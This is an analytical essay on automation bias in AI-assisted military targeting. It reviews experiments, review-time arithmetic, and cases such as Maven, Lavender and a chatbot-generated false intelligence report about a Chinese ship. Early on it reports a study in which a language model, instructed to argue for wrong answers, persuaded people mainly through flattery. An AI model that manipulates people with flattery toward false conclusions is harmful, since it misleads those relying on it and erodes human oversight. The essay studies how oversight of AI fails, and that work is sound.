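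*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments. Participants answered 30 difficult two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of them with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. In the first experiment, the adviser was a language model. For the first four conversations, the researchers instructed it to argue for the right answer always, half the time or never. The fifth conversation tested how much the model's record affected its influence.

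When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for a model that had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the consistently right model persuaded them 38 percent of the time and the consistently wrong one 48 percent. Jones and colleagues describe the two as equally persuasive in that case.

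Participants relied heavily on the model from the beginning and pulled back only when feedback showed them its mistakes. This complicates the idea that people become less vigilant because a machine has been right for a long time, since these participants trusted the model before it had any track record.

In another of the experiments, conversations with the model were substantially more persuasive than a one-line hint stating only which answer it favoured. This is probably the closest evidence so far that the form of the advice matters, although a conversation offers more than fluent wording because the model can also give reasons and respond to doubts. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. In a further experiment with feedback, participants followed language models 83 percent of the time and human advisers 65 percent.

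The questions were hard for people. In a trial run, a separate group got only 47 percent right, no better than guessing, so participants often had little knowledge to help them resist a bad argument. A trained analyst with separate imagery would be in a stronger position, but professional knowledge may not be enough. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomized trial in which physicians showed automation bias when they used an advanced language model for diagnosis.

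The participants who got no feedback followed a consistently wrong model about half the time. This is the most worrying result for targeting, because strike reviewers are in a similar position and seldom learn promptly whether they were right.

Asking the software more questions may not help much. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), researchers inserted plausible false information into a language model that 77 people used for three tasks. The people least misled tended to read the task carefully at the start and to work more independently after verifying the model's response. Those most misled kept going back to the model's answers. Some of them hesitated at first and asked follow-up questions, but then accepted what the model told them. In an approval log, such questions would look like careful review, even though every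 answer came from the system under review.

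## How soldiers and civilians respond to AI advice in targeting experiments

Few of the classic experiments on automation bias involved soldiers or weapons, but several research groups have since tested people on military tasks, such as identifying aircraft or deciding whether to fire a missile. Participants' responses ranged from heavy deference to outright suspicion of the machine. Much of the difference seems to depend on whether people could check the advice against what they could see themselves.

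### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

The largest of these experiments, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), tested 9,000 adults from the general public, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with partly hidden aircraft and a time limit of seven or ten seconds.

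In most of these rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. The researchers attributed the advice to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. They said the adviser had either completed "extensive testing and training" or was still going through it. They also chose at random whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Because the advice was random, it should have contradicted their first answers only about half the time. If they rarely switched when the advice agreed with them, they switched in a little under half of the rounds where it disagreed.

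Horowitz and Kahn also scored each participant's background in AI, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the least background, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent for those with the most. The researchers interpret this as aversion to AI among novices, automation bias among people who know a little, and balanced reliance among people who know a lot.

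Switching rates can't support all of these conclusions, because the 16 percent figure combines people who switched to follow correct advice with people who switched to follow incorrect advice. People with the most background switched even less often than the supposedly averse novices, so by this measure alone they would look more averse. Few participants scored near the top of the scale, so that end of the curve is also the least certain.

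A separate comparison of good and bad switches provides better support. Among participants who had done poorly in practice, those with more background in AI tended to make better choices about when to listen to it. The share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as AI background increased.

How often people switched their answers also varied with their skill at the task. Those who got every practice round right later switched about 18 percent of the time, while those who got none right switched over 25 percent of the time after AI advice. The best performers switched more often when the AI had completed its testing (about 20 percent of rounds) than when it had not (16 percent).

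### West Point cadets and civilians

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to future army officers at the US Military Academy at West Point. Their course director invited 529 cadets, and 236 completed the task in May 2025. The researchers compared the 236 with the 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

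The researchers measured mistakes using only the five easier rounds, in which participants could check an answer by matching the aircraft's wings and tail to a guide. The table covers the easier rounds in which an AI gave the advice.

| Result | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, share of all these rounds | 9.0% (143 rounds) | 3.9% (20 rounds) |
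| Same error, estimated share of rounds with wrong advice | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Kept the first answer after correct advice, share of all these rounds | 45.1% (718 rounds) | 44.4% (229 rounds) |

The error rates of 9.0 and 3.9 percent include the rounds, about half of the total, in which the advice was right and nobody could make this error. A regression, a statistical model that adjusts for other differences between the groups, gives rates of 18.2 and 8.3 percent for the 870 rounds with wrong advice. These rates are roughly double because the regression leaves out about half of the rounds but none of the errors. They are the better guide to how people respond when software makes a mistake.

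The cadets made this error only 20 times, so their true rate is uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 4 to 12 percent for cadets and from 15 to 21 percent for civilians. The intervals don't overlap, so the gap between the groups is probably real.

The figures of about 45 percent, which Kahn and colleagues present as algorithm aversion, are much harder to interpret because they count every participant who kept their first answer after correct advice, including those who were already right. About 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds should have had correct advice. For all 229 of the cadets' unchanged answers to be real rejections, their first answers would have had to be wrong in nearly nine of every ten of those rounds. In practice they had been right 77 percent of the time.

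A rough correction assumes that cadets also started out right in 77 percent of the 258 rounds. They would then have been wrong at first in about 59 rounds, switching to the right answer in about 29 and staying wrong in about 30. By this estimate, cadets who needed the correct advice rejected it about half the time, though a difference of a few rounds would change the figure a lot.

Under the same assumption, cadets whose first answer was right and who then received wrong advice would have followed it about 11 percent of the time. So Kahn and colleagues may well be correct that cadets were more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice, although the published 44 percent does not show it.

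The cadets rejected roughly 69 percent of the AI's wrong recommendations, assuming they had already made the same mistake in 23 percent of the rounds with wrong advice and deferred to the AI in another 8 percent. About three-quarters of the wrong recommendations they accepted would then come from their own misidentifications, which the AI's advice only confirmed, rather than from deference. If people like these staffed an approval step, improving their identification skills would help more than making them more resistant to the software.

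Cadets changed their decisions about as often on the advice of a human analyst as on the advice of an algorithm. They did so nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had completed its testing, while the young civilians hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is sensible, provided the description of its testing is true. But a reviewer who relies on a system's certification will keep giving it extra trust after it has started to fail.

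### From cadets to operators

All the participants answered before they saw any advice. An operator often sees the software's nomination first, and other experiments have found that people agree with wrong suggestions more often in that order. The cadets' 8.3 percent may therefore underestimate the rate among operators who see the nomination first.

The engineer Mary Cummings studied an interface for the US Navy's Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that a controller can redirect in flight. Tests of a simple decision aid for the controllers showed a potential for automation bias, and more automation did not necessarily improve their performance. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) treats the design of such an interface as both an ethical and a technical matter, because the design can affect who feels accountable for the decision.

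The aircraft experiment could not measure omission errors either. In the rounds without advice, participants gave one answer and could not revise it. The results therefore can't show whether cadets would notice a threat or a school that the software had failed to flag.

The error rates also come from conditions that favour the reviewer. The researchers left out the five harder rounds, in which the picture completely hid one of the identifying features, so nobody could verify the advice by eye. Targeting staff who work from a blurred image or a summary of intercepted calls may be closer to those harder rounds. In addition, about half of the advice was wrong, whereas errors in a working targeting system should be much rarer and so easier to miss.

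The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets took it three years later, which complicates the comparison between the groups. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap matters little because identifying an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology. But people's willingness to follow an AI may have changed in those years, when chatbots became common. The researchers themselves attribute some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI to the later date.

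The civilians also correctly told friend from enemy in only 52 percent of the practice rounds, barely better than guessing. Some may have misunderstood the task or put little effort into it. People who are guessing have little reason to stick to their answers, so part of the gap between the groups may reflect how seriously each took the exercise. The regression adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill and effort.

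Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI made the cadets more careful. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, and in the regression neither background in AI nor attitudes toward it predicted who followed wrong advice. The cadets may also have been more careful because West Point selects its students, or because people who expect to make such decisions in combat concentrate harder. The results may not apply to serving operators, who have more experience but also work long shifts and under orders.

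### Random advice about whether to kill

People deferred to the AI far more in experiments where they had to decide whether to kill and could not check its advice. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked participants to play the operator of an armed drone and reminded them that mistakes could cause children to suffer and die.

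In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight greyscale images for 650 milliseconds each, with symbols marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to identify the missing symbol from memory. A robot gave its opinion, and participants answered again before choosing whether to fire a missile. The robot warned that it could make mistakes, but its opinions were actually random, and it disagreed with participants half the time.

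| Result | Laboratory experiment (135 people) | Online experiment (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First identifications that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Identifications reversed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions on firing that went against the first identification after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Identifications that were correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

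Participants started with better information than the robot, which had no information about the right answers, but they lost much of that advantage by following its advice. In the online experiment, their answers after the robot disagreed with them were less accurate than chance. When it agreed, they kept their answers about 98 percent of the time, and their confidence rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale.

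In an approval step, a reviewer who independently reaches the same wrong conclusion as the software will probably feel more certain than one who worked without it, and will have less reason to look again.

Participants had some reason to defer, though. Their initial confidence averaged only about 55 out of 100, and those who kept their answers when the robot disagreed had been more confident than those who switched. Online participants also rated the robots as better at the task than themselves. If that had been true, switching would often have been the right choice. They overrated the robot, but had no good way to discover this, because the image alone didn't show which answer was right and nobody told them whether their answers had been correct.

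The robot's appearance made little difference. In the online experiment, participants reversed 67.9 percent of their identifications when a talking, humanlike robot disagreed and 65.1 percent when a plain machine disagreed through a text box. Military software looks more like the text box, and the reversals in that condition can't be attributed to a humanlike appearance.

Participants who first identified civilians were less likely to change their minds than those who first identified enemies. The robot therefore had more success talking people out of a strike than into one, although it often succeeded at both.

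Holbrook and colleagues did not try to reproduce military procedure, and say that their task does not resemble it. The laboratory participants came from a university, and the others took part online. The experiments show that an untrained person's reluctance to kill, even with children's lives supposedly at stake, does not reliably protect against bad advice, but they do not show that a trained drone crew would reverse two-thirds of its decisions.

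### Labels that soldiers ignored

An Australian experiment that gave trainee officers a clear view of the scene produced the opposite result. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports the 2024 experiment with 81 participants. Each one watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds through the sight of a remote-controlled gun and decided whether to shoot the person who appeared. The rules allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

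Some clips had no labels, and others had correct or incorrect labels like those of object-recognition software, which draws a box around an item and names it. Neither the presence nor the accuracy of the labels had a statistically significant effect on whether the trainees decided correctly.

Neither wrong nor correct labels had a detectable effect on the trainees' accuracy, although the trainees had plenty of room to improve. In one set of clips, they were much more likely to make the wrong decision when the person carried a camera than when the person carried a rifle. The wrong decision in the camera clips was to shoot, so a correct label could have prevented some of those shots.

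Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees trusted what they saw, partly because the researchers had warned them that labels could be wrong. A warning can't be the whole explanation, since people followed Holbrook's robot even though it also said it was fallible. The trainees were watching the scene as they decided, while Holbrook's participants had to remember a symbol they had seen for less than a second.

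The type of advice also differed. A person shown a label naming an object must still decide what to do, whereas a targeting recommendation leaves little to decide. With only 81 participants, the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect of the labels in either direction.

Ignoring correct information from a machine can be as deadly as following bad information. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 after failing to act on data from the ship's Aegis combat system, which Kahn and colleagues say had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner.

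### What officers say they trust

Surveys mostly find that military personnel are cautious about AI. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko 2024) reports that US service members questioned the merits of teaming up with AI in a hypothetical war against a major power. In a survey that Lushenko conducted with the philosopher Robert Sparrow, cadets distinguished between AI used on the battlefield and AI that advises leaders in the war room.

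In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) reports an October 2023 survey of senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The survey used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge descriptions of a system while the researcher varies its features to measure how much each one affects their judgment. The officers trusted AI more when it served non-lethal purposes, was more precise, remained under some human control and was subject to international oversight. They weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission.

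The finding about human control suggests that requiring a person to approve a system's output may raise officers' trust in the same software the approval is supposed to check. Lushenko did not test whether this added trust makes anyone less careful, but it is one way Sagan's concern about redundancies could come true.

People's reasons for distrusting AI also vary. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military ethical decisions, participants often doubted that a robot adviser could understand morality. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer". Nobody who had the robot adviser described following it blindly, and those who agreed with it gave their own reasons. But people rarely say they defer blindly, and stated distrust predicts behaviour as poorly here as it did with Skitka's students.

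### Israeli personnel and proposed strikes

The largest study of military personnel, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), measured their decisions about strikes. According to the summary in Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, it used a close replica of a real AI targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. It found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage.

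*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study that Shereshevsky conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, although Shereshevsky cautions that this is one study with clear limitations.

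This experiment is important evidence against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer proposes. Military personnel using a realistic interface did not automatically approve the AI's advice, which critics who predict automatic approval need to explain. The experiment also suggests that military personnel become more cautious about AI as the danger to civilians grows.

However, reviewers who are warier of software than of human analysts may still be bad at catching its mistakes. For example, a reviewer who approves 80 percent of the wrong nominations from analysts and 70 percent of those from software would be averse to algorithms by this measure, but would still let through most of the software's errors. Personnel may also approve fewer AI nominations only because they need less doubt to reject one, in which case they would reject more of the correct ones too.

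The effect of extra detail can also be interpreted in more than one way. The researchers report that features explaining the AI's output reduced aversion and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. This is an improvement when a nomination is sound, because the reviewer has less reason to reject it merely for coming from a machine. When a nomination is unsound, detail that exposes a weak source or an old photograph gives the reviewer a better chance of refusing the strike, but if the detail only sets out the reasoning that misled the software, it could remove the suspicion that might have stopped the error.

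## How speed and volume shrink the time for review

Participants in several of these experiments judged only ten or twelve cases each, while reviewers in a large air campaign may face hundreds of nominations a day. The time available for each nomination depends on how fast nominations arrive and how many reviewers are on duty.

### Reviewer-hours and queues

Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets in 24 hours and a proper review takes 30 minutes. The reviews would take 500 hours of work, so about 21 people would have to be reviewing around the clock. With eight-hour shifts, that would require 63 people, not counting cover for days off.

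If 1,000 nominations arrive each day and each review takes half an hour, a team with 20 people on duty around the clock completes 960 reviews a day and falls 40 behind. After a week, 280 nominations are waiting, and a new one waits seven hours for review. With five people on duty, each nomination can have about seven minutes. The five could instead spend half an hour on each of 240 nominations and approve the other 760 without review, but then they would catch at most about a quarter of the errors, however skilled they were. At 20 seconds per nomination, one person can get through all 1,000 in under six hours.

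Even 21 people would struggle, because nominations do not arrive evenly. A team that is busy 99 percent of the time has almost no spare time to clear a backlog, so nominations from one burst are still waiting when the next burst arrives. The table uses a standard formula from queueing theory, which assumes that nominations arrive at random moments, day after day, and that review times vary widely around the 30-minute average.

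| Reviewers on duty | Share of time they are busy | Average wait before a review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | Keeps growing |
| 21 | 99% | About 2 hours 50 minutes |
| 22 | 95% | About 19 minutes |
| 25 | 83% | About 2 minutes |

Adding four people cuts the average wait from nearly three hours to about two minutes, but the team of 25 is idle for a sixth of its time. An organization looking for savings may see that idle time as waste, although it allows everyone to work at a proper pace.

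A review team with no spare capacity can let target nominations wait or spend less time on each one. Waiting is usually safer for civilians, since a target in the queue has not yet been approved for a strike, but commanders notice the delay when a launcher drives away. Nobody notices a shallower check at the time, because a missed error is recorded as an ordinary approval. An overloaded team will therefore tend to shorten its reviews even if nobody orders it to.

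### What hurry does to judgment

Less time may also make people rely more on the software. Just Security warns that excessive trust in AI and the loss of skills may erode independent judgment, particularly in high-pressure or fast-paced operations. But neither that warning nor the list of influences that Goddard and colleagues compiled shows how many more wrong recommendations people accept when they have one minute for review instead of ten.

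The experiments described earlier give only indirect evidence. The nurses in the simulated emergencies and the people who took advice from Holbrook's robot were all hurried, so the results can't show how much better they would have done with more time.

Time pressure could make people rely on advice more or less. A person who is short of time will probably cut the checking first, but may instead ignore advice that takes time to read and go with a first impression. Ignoring the advice is harder in an approval step, because the reviewer has to respond to the recommendation.

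Time pressure most likely makes reviewers defer more to the AI's recommendations, but how much more is uncertain. When review times are very short, this tendency matters less, because a reviewer with 20 seconds can hardly open a second file, compare two dates or call the analyst who wrote the report.

### Twenty people in place of two thousand

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched an exercise in June 2023. In these exercises, units practise finding, identifying and prioritizing targets, and end by firing live rounds at practice targets. Maven highlights images for analysts to look at, then carries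 the strike request through the chain of command for approval.

With Maven, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Many people regard the Iraq cell as the most efficient in US military history.

The comparison measures efficiency, which is also how the corps's commander, General Michael Kurilla, judged the project's progress. It does not show whether the 20 people caught as many wrong targets as the 2,000 did. A practice range is also a poor place to test that, because families don't move into the target buildings there after the last photograph is taken.

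Some of the saved labour was clerical. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in a video quoted by KTVZ that the work used to run across eight or nine systems, with people "literally moving detections left and right". Automating that work need not reduce the time for review, and it should prevent copying mistakes. Probasco describes the manual process as full of chances for error.

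However, each handover also gave somebody a chance to notice that a detection looked odd. In Perrow's terms, the handovers were unplanned buffers. Software that joins the steps together removes these buffers along with the tedious work, so the person giving formal approval has to catch whatever others used to catch at the handovers.

Army leaders hope to go much faster. Probasco reports a vision of 1,000 high-quality decisions in an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people shared those decisions equally and did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. That could be plenty for dismissing an obvious farm truck, but it is very little for deciding to bomb a house. According to C4ISRNET, an Army general said a "target pass" with Maven already takes under a minute. This probably measures how fast a target moves through the system, not how long anyone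 thinks about it.

Slashdot's *US Army Says It Could Acquire Targets Faster With 'Advanced AI'* describes a similar ambition, citing a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Army told the auditors that it had used AI to identify 55 targets a day and could reach 5,000 a day with more advanced tools. If each review took half an hour, 55 targets would require about 28 reviewer-hours a day, or little more than one person on duty around the clock. With 5,000 targets, the same staff would have about 20 seconds for each. The Army would need about 104 people on duty at all times to spend half an hour on each one.

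### A thousand targets on the first day

In the war with Iran, numbers like these came from combat instead of exercises. Maven contributed to the 1,000 strikes of the first day, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* relays reports that Anthropic's language model Claude also helped orchestrate them.

Striking 1,000 targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but this rate does not show how long anyone spent reviewing each target. Many reviewers can work at once, and they may have reviewed many of the deliberate targets before the war began. A military would use most of its prepared list on the opening day of a planned campaign. With 50 days of preparation, for example, reviewers could cover 1,000 targets at 20 a day.

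When review happens early, the facts can change before the strike. When US forces struck a girls' school in Minab in the first days of the war, outdated data had reportedly labelled it as a military facility.

The following weeks may be better evidence of how review works under pressure, because a prepared list runs down and new targets appear. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told a House subcommittee in May that Maven and a related data platform had enabled strikes on more than 13,000 targets "in just weeks" and had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". Stanley also said that the time needed to synchronize targeting across the Middle East command had fallen "from weeks to hours". The figure in seconds therefore can't cover the whole process, and Stanley does not say which part it covers.

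If "weeks" means six weeks, 13,000 targets come to about 310 a day. Reviewing each one for half an hour would take only six or seven people working around the clock, and Maven has more than 50,000 users. A military with that many users could clearly staff careful review at this pace, so the volume alone did not force anyone to skim.

There are far fewer people authorized to approve a strike than there are analysts. A commander who personally approved 310 targets in a 16-hour day would have about three minutes for each, with no time for anything else. Delegating the decision or relying on a staff summary relieves that pressure. But a commander who reads only the summary depends on the staff having really reviewed the targets.

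The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that an operator who must approve a thousand recommendations in a day is rubber-stamping. That seems fair for one operator on a 12-hour shift, who would have 43 seconds per recommendation, but not for a well-staffed team sharing the same thousand. We can't determine from a count of strikes which of these arrangements US forces used.

### The dispute over Lavender

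The best-known figure for review time comes from the war in Gaza. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an article in +972 Magazine, which is run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system of that name to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination.

According to the passage reproduced in Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check thoroughly why the machine had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp", and that they would normally spend about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, just to make sure the target was male.

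The report also put Lavender's error rate at 10 percent, according to an opinion column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). Some of the people Lavender wrongly marked shared a name with a Hamas member or had inherited a phone number.

These examples suggest that what reviewers checked was a bigger problem than how long they spent checking. A reviewer who only confirmed that the target was male would still approve a man marked by mistake because of his name or phone, even after ten minutes of review. If Lavender marked 1,000 people and 100 of them were wrong, the check would catch only the women among those 100.

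The army says that the system's output is only advisory and that humans make the key decisions. That can be true even if the 20-second account is accurate, because an officer who glances at a file and approves it has formally made the decision. The disagreement is over what the officer did before deciding. Records of how long each file stayed open and how many targets officers rejected would be better evidence of that than either side's description.

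According to The Conversation, the report relies on six unnamed sources in Israeli intelligence, and The Guardian's parallel report used the same six, so it doesn't independently confirm the first. The 20-second figure is one person's description of their own habit, not an average across the army. However, the sources were insiders describing their own side's conduct.

Shereshevsky found that Israeli personnel approved strikes less readily when the information came from software. This does not necessarily contradict the report, because participants in an experiment are asked to judge each case. When officers have standing permission to adopt a whole list, their doubts about the software may never affect a decision.

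### The law of stretched systems

David Woods, who studies how complex systems adapt and fail, expects that an army will rarely use the hours software saves to review each target for longer. His "law of stretched systems", as Counter-Errorism's *Episode 15* summarizes it from a 2025 interview, holds that leaders seldom use a new capability to lower the workload or create a safe buffer. They use it to increase output, so the system ends up working as close to its limits as before. In Resilience Foundations' *Video 7 The Laws of Fluency and Stretched Systems*, Woods says such adaptations are necessary for a system to function but can make it brittle later if people do not manage them.

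Commanders have an incentive to behave this way because the evening briefing shows a doubling of strikes but not the errors that a longer review prevented. Speed also has military value. Cory Simpson, a former legal adviser to US Special Operations Command, told KTVZ that AI is speeding up the "OODA loop", a military term for the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The side that completes the cycle faster has an advantage, which a commander who leaves slack in the process may give up to an opponent. A slow review might also get the reviewer's own soldiers killed.

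Maven fits the law fairly well. The 18th Airborne Corps first used its gain to reduce staff rather than keep more people to check each target more thoroughly. Its leaders then hoped for 1,000 decisions an hour. In his statement to Congress, Stanley contrasts Maven with the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, where "scaling operations meant scaling people". The old arrangement was slow, but the analysts a military added to find more targets could also notice mistakes, an unplanned side effect. With software, nominations can multiply while the number of people looking at them stays the same.

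Stanley's other figures are harder to interpret. During the Iran war, the number of users grew fourfold and daily consumption of AI data grew eightfold, so the average user consumed about twice as much. Data consumption is not a count of targets, so this could mean that each user was handling more targets, but some of the increase could also have come from reviewers looking up more evidence.

Lavender is a closer example of volume shrinking the time for review. Before the war, according to Fortune (2024), the Israeli army allowed assassinations only after a thorough assessment found the target to be a senior Hamas operative. Truthdig's *Israel Using AI to Write Kill Lists in Gaza* describes the program's purpose as removing the "human bottleneck" in assessing intelligence. On this account, the army used its new capacity to add tens of thousands of names to its target list, which left less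 time to review each one.

Reviewing each of 20,000 names for half an hour would have taken 10,000 hours, or one 40-hour week for 250 analysts. A large army could have found that many people, but half an hour may be far too short to establish that a stranger belongs to an armed group. At a full working day per name, the same 250 analysts would have needed 16 weeks.

A policy decision was also a cause. The army widened its targeting after the attack of October 7, 2023, and would probably have wanted many more targets even without Lavender, though the software made a list of that length practical.

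Woods's law is also hard to refute, because the word "rarely" allows for some leaders who choose the safer use. A military that quietly used new software to double its review time would be a counterexample, but outsiders might never hear of it because it would have no impressive figure to announce. The law is better treated as a warning about what happens when nobody deliberately chooses the safer use. A commander can choose it by limiting nominations to the number that reviewers have time to read.

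### Approval at machine speed before Congress

On September 16, 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Military Times).

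The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston.

Two of these organizations had already stated their demands in June. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) says that AI is increasing the speed and scale of attacks, and calls on companies and states to stop supplying AI for the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) makes the narrower demand that speed and scale stay within human cognitive capacities. This would make the number of attacks depend on what reviewers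 can absorb.

The Pentagon had no representative among the five witnesses, but it had answered this kind of criticism before the hearing. A Defense Department official told NOTUS that the military ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US forces in the Middle East, said in a video quoted by Newswav that humans will always decide what to shoot and when. He added that AI can shorten processes from hours or days to seconds.

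Cooper's two claims are compatible if the seconds refer to gathering and sorting data. In that case, faster software could leave commanders more time to think. But the witnesses were asking whether the person making the decision has time to make it properly, and the Pentagon's answer is about who that person is.

The Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act, a bill introduced in July, has a similar gap. It would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses of AI-enabled systems, and a 20-second approval would satisfy that wording. Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026) supports the bill's aim but argues that control can't be reduced to "who clicks last".

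To judge whether approval works at this pace, Congress would need to know how many people review nominations, how long they spend on each and how many they reject. Stanley's statement in May gave the number of targets and the gain in speed, but none of those three figures.

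## Whether the reviewer has independent information

More time helps reviewers only if they have something to check a recommendation against. Suppose software reports that a warehouse holds rockets. An officer who spends an hour rereading the report still won't know whether it is true. To find out, the officer needs information from another source.

| What the reviewer reads | Mistakes this can expose |
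|---|---|
| The software's summary again | Contradictions within the summary |
| The records behind the summary | Facts that the software misread, left out or invented |
| Recent evidence from another source, such as a new photograph | Records that are false or out of date |

A second look at the same data is a weak check because both readers will miss an error in the data itself, as the earlier calculation of common-mode failures showed. Their agreement shouldn't make anyone much more confident that the warehouse holds rockets.

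It can be hard to tell whether two pieces of evidence are independent. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ramos describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009, 20 hours into a firefight. Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement through their scopes, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorized them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded. Perhaps the snipers and gunners expected to see enemy fighters because of the radio messages, in which case the three sources were worth little more than one.

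A summary can hide this kind of dependence, along with the uncertainty in the original evidence. For example, three reports about the warehouse might all repeat one informant, who thought some crates "may" contain rockets. An AI system could condense them into a statement that multiple reports place rockets in the warehouse. The reader would no longer know that the reports relied on one informant, who was unsure.

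Human analysts make the same mistake. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming program at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question or explain where their data came from. She said AI makes it easier to be confident while having "so much less visibility into where the data is coming from".

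### What Stanislav Petrov knew

According to Keating, people who want a human in the loop for nuclear weapons are presumably thinking of someone like Stanislav Petrov. Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning bunker on the night of September 26, 1983, when the computer reported a missile launch from the United States and then four more. He correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The warning satellites had registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as missile launches.

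In later interviews, Petrov gave several reasons for his decision. He had learned to expect a first strike with a huge number of missiles, so an attack with only five made little sense. He knew the satellite system was new and did not fully trust it. Ground radar, which worked separately from the satellites, had not detected any missiles.

The radar evidence was weaker than it sounds, because missiles that had just taken off would still have been below the radar's horizon. Petrov's best evidence was therefore his understanding of how a nuclear war would probably begin, which did not come from the computer but could not rule out a small opening attack.

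He made the decision in about five minutes. A missile from the United States would have taken roughly half an hour to arrive, so waiting for radar to confirm or rule out an attack would have used up much of the time Soviet leaders had to respond.

Luck also played a part. Petrov later said he had thought the odds were about even. If the same fault had produced hundreds of false launches instead of five, he would have lost his best reason for doubting them. He also believed his colleagues, whose education was purely military, would have reported an attack if they had been on duty. But Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might have had their own doubts, so we can't know that a different report would have started a war.

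Petrov's decision shows that a person with independent knowledge can stop a computer's error, but we can't tell from one success how often people do so. The false alarm was also unusually suspicious. A reviewer has no comparable reason for doubt when a building beside a naval base is listed as part of the base.

### The Chinese ship

US forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship in spring 2026 when people acted on a false report that no one had yet checked properly. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on September 18 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) summarizes their account in detail.

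An analyst at US Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which military decision-makers usually trust, and circulated it.

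Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the report more closely. They found that the analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. Commanders then called off the operation, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

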